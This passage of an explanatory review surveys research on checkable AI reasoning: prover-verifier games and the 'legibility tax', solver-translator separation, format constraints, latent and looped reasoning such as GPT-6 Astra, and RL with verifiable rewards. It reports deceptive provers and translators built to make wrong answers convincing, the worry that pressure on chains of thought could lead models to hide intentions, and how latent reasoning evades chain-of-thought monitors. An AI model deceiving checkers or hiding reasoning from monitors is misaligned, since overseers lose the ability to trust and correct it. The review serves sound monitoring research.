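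Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model, which had learned from derivations written by people. However, its accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% with training for correctness alone, which would mean that the starting model scored about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap of about 20 points a "legibility tax".

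These figures are rough estimates. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more readable. They also used a single set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of its usual size, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The finding that people increasingly missed the deceptive prover's mistakes comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that the underlying protocol has important theoretical limitations.

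Kirchner and colleagues did not require any particular structure, but their training still prescribes reasoning to some extent because it favours arguments that a small model can follow. The small model was trained on human derivations, so it might give a low score to a valid but unfamiliar method. School arithmetic offers few opportunities to test this.

### Separating the solver from the writer

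Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the loss of accuracy by letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn the result into a readable solution. They also saw a safety advantage, since putting pressure on a chain of thought might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee tested this idea with small, old models. They trained Llama-2-7B to solve school arithmetic problems, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, while a second, deceptive translator wrote solutions that supported wrong answers.

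| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation could reduce accuracy only slightly. When the solver is wrong, a translator that always produced the most persuasive argument possible would make the mistake more convincing. Training therefore penalized especially convincing translations of wrong answers.

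The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the two jobs. In that game, the model had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee say could have been another main cause of its low score. They observed that the translated solutions became shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people found them easier to check.

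Translating a solver's reasoning into checkable text can also lose information in ways that accuracy figures don't measure. Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" because it preserves the answer, but its text doesn't have to resemble how the solver reached it. Someone monitoring the solver's intentions would therefore still need the original chain of thought.

Developers do not seem to have made those original chains especially readable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models progressively longer openings from stronger models' reasoning and measured how much each addition helped them answer. It used 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models. The leading open models did relatively poorly either on this measure or on measures of efficiency such as length and repetition.

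### Answering in a required format

Many programs that use language models need answers in a fixed structure such as JSON, which puts information in named fields. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested whether requiring such a structure affects more than presentation. It gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and compared their free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

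The table shows average accuracy for six of the models, with changes in percentage points. None of them had a separate thinking stage in these tests.

| Model | Free answer | Prompt asks for a format | Software also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
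| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six models with public weights became less accurate on average. Three of the four commercial models did not when the prompt only asked for the format.

Earlier research had mostly blamed the software that enforces a format, which blocks any text that would break the rules at each step. If a model has a 70% chance of writing "First" and a 20% chance of writing an opening bracket, but the format requires a bracket, the software forces the bracket. This could push the model into text it would rarely have produced otherwise.

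Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by keeping the prompt the same and switching enforcement on and off. In the open models, asking for a format reduced accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it reduced accuracy by a further 1.6 points. Accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the effect was already present when the prompt asked for the format without enforcing it. Structured answers were usually shorter than free-form ones, and answers changed from right to wrong most often when the format made the response much shorter or much longer. This is consistent with the idea that format requests make some models cut their reasoning short, but the correlation does not prove it.

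Enforcing a format can still lower a model's score sharply. When software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its score on the mathematics problems fell by 59 points. It sometimes wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. Lee and colleagues think the model's developers may have trained it for JSON in a way that did not carry over to other formats.

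Letting the model reason before it formats the answer removes most of the loss on reasoning tasks. Having the model answer freely and then convert its answer in response to a second request gave significantly better results than answering directly in the format in 42 of the 72 comparisons, and worse results in two. A separate thinking stage before the formatted answer improved results in 43 comparisons and worsened them in 11. On writing tasks, converting afterwards removed only part of the loss. Qwen3-8B's score for writing quality fell by 13.7 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, and by 6.1 when it wrote freely and then converted the text.

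*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that following a format uses some of the capacity a model needs for the problem, so the format lowers accuracy only when the problem is near the limit of what the model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, while the smaller Haiku lost 36 points in the structured one. Delaying the structure recovered 80% to 87% of the accuracy the weaker models lost.

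Lee and colleagues found no such loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, so model size cannot be the whole explanation. They tested simple formats, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and warn that more complex formats could give different results. A required reasoning field can even help, as it did for OLMo 3.1 32B by preventing the low-effort guesses that the model gave on 16% of the logic puzzles when it could write freely.

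A format that leaves no room for reasoning restricts a model more. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no text for reasoning, can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. This is because a transformer that writes no reasoning can perform only a fixed number of consecutive steps.

### Thinking without words

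Writing out the working gives a transformer more steps, but it also forces the model to express each intermediate result in words. Latent reasoning models avoid this by feeding activations back into the network directly. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the basic procedure, which in simplified notation is

*h*ₜ = *F*(*x*, *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ) and *e*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ).

Here *x* is the prompt, *F* is the network, and *h*ₜ is the list of activations the network produces at the end of step *t*. The function *g* turns these activations into the next input, *e*ₜ₊₁, either by leaving them unchanged or by adjusting them. After a chosen number of steps, the model starts writing its answer as usual. An ordinary model has to choose a word at every step and use that word as the next input.

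A piece of text chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas *h*ₜ may contain thousands of numbers. A latent model can therefore keep several possible continuations open when an ordinary model would have to pick one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports evidence that latent models can hold several lines of reasoning at once. It also describes a theoretical trade-off in which high certainty helps a latent model carry out exact steps but makes it worse at exploring alternatives.

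The best-known example is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024. They started with a model that wrote out its reasoning and replaced the written steps with latent ones in stages. Using the small model GPT-2, they reported that written reasoning was less accurate than Coconut on a logic task that required search (about 78% versus 97%) but more accurate on school arithmetic (about 43% versus 34%). A related method, CODI, trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into activations.

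Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, take a more modest approach. They repeat some of their layers before writing each piece of text. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a network with four layers that runs through the middle two three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4.

This gives it eight steps of processing without any additional weights. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) describes a Google study in which a network with *k* layers, repeated *L* times, came close to an ordinary network with *k* × *L* layers on many reasoning tasks. It also cites a 2025 study by Geiping and colleagues in which, after many loops, a model with 3.5 billion parameters used about as much computing as one with 50 billion. The small model's abilities did not match those of every model of that size, so the article overstates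 the result when it says that the looped model matched one with 50 billion parameters.

### Looping in GPT-6 Astra

Looped models drew public concern in September 2026, when The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth and that this could hide some or all of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the depth of computation in the company's current leading models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

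Depth is a useful way to compare these designs because it limits how many consecutive steps a model can perform before it has to write something. An ordinary model with 100 layers can perform about 100 steps between one piece of text and the next. Doubling the depth by looping would allow about 200, and a model like Coconut that has ten latent thoughts before it writes could perform about 1,000. Astral Codex Ten points out that a company could also reach 200 by building a network with 200 separate layers, which would attract much less attention. On Pachocki's figures, Astra is far from a model that thinks entirely in activations. It also still writes chains of thought, which OpenAI's monitors could read in the tests described earlier.

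Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, doubts that looping explains why Astra's chains are short. He thinks a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs less backtracking, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of his *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more text than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. This plausibly explains the length, but not why some of Astra's chains were less informative than Sol's even at equal length. The later OpenAI study reported by Inc. Russia lists design among the causes of declining transparency, so the question is still open.

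Models can also get better at working without written reasoning even if their design stays the same. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, report that the length of the tasks that models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. At that rate, the tenfold rise that the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggested for Astra would have taken more than three years.

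Nobody appears to have published a comparison of two leading models that differ only in whether they reason in words, so the effect of readable reasoning on a frontier model's capability and computing needs is unknown. The closest measurement is OpenAI's comparison of model sizes, in which the model that was easier to monitor needed more computing and was slightly less capable. Keeping some text also has practical advantages. As Astral Codex Ten explains, models learn to reason in words partly by imitating people, and there is no comparable supply of human thoughts recorded as activations. Extra loops also use computing that could go toward writing a longer chain.

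Redwood Research wants developers to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. Its *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns an idea from Google DeepMind into a measure of how many consecutive steps a model can take without writing them down. Its *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would apply to internal prototypes as well as released models. Outsiders might not need to see the designs, because employee interviews and a whistleblower channel might be enough. The measure would show the most hidden computation a model could do, but not what the model used it for.

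Checks on results work equally well on latent models. A program can multiply 89 by 97, a kernel can check a Lean proof, and a log can show which files an agent opened. Researchers can still plant a hint in a prompt and see whether the answer changes. But a step checker or a chain-of-thought monitor has no text to read while the model reasons in its activations. If the model writes a solution afterwards, a checker can establish whether the argument is valid, but not whether the model used it. Researchers can still probe the activations, or alter a latent thought to see whether the answer depends on it. These methods are less mature than reading text, and a latent thought may not correspond to any word.

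### Learning from problems with known answers

The demand for checkable work also affects which problems a model is trained on, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check. Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that such training mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, and can reduce the range of problems it can solve at all.

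Their evidence uses a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in a share *p* of independent attempts, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. Before training, the model solves the easy problem 40% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one.

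| Attempts at each problem | Average pass@*k* before training | Average pass@*k* after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model does more than twice as well with one attempt, but with a hundred, the original model usually solves both problems while the trained model still solves only one. Yue and colleagues found a similar crossover in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Given enough attempts, the original models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could.

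The training method may explain this. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer, so they provide no training signal for that problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the weights the model would need for its rare successes.

Pass@*k* can overstate what the original model could do, because more attempts mean more lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses by reading some of the successful solutions and by including programming problems, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests.

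Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on competition mathematics even with many attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on how well that model detected faulty arguments.

The models may also not have trained for long enough. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025) by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The largest gains came on tasks where the original had been weak. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already strong, the range of solvable problems stayed the same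 or shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

The two sets of results are compatible. Training on checkable problems can sharpen existing abilities in one area and add new ones in another, depending on the starting model, the tasks and the length of training. But the line between sharpening and adding is unclear. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row might still have a success rate of 0.3%, so the experiments cannot show that it was unable to solve a problem. And raising a success rate from one in a billion to one in ten is as good as adding a new ability for anyone who has to pay for the attempts.

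The narrowing matters more to someone with a sound checker, who can make thousands of attempts, keep the one that passes, and therefore use even rare solutions. A user without a checker has to rely on the first answer and will usually prefer the trained model.

There is less evidence about tasks that have no good check. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained only on checkable problems, did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, and they added other kinds of training for DeepSeek-R1. Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and found that most gains in mathematics did not carry over well to other areas, though many of the tasks in those areas also had answer keys. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning transferred its gains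 better than one trained to imitate solutions, which often became worse at other tasks.

Lee and colleagues' tests of output formats included 500 writing tasks with no correct answer. Switching on the thinking stage raised GPT-5 nano's score for free writing from 61.7 to 71.1, while Qwen3-32B's hardly changed (56.7 and 56.6). This shows that a thinking stage can help some models with writing, but not that practice on mathematics was the reason, since both models had many other kinds of training. Another language model, GPT-5.2, gave the scores, so they measure writing quality by that model's standards.
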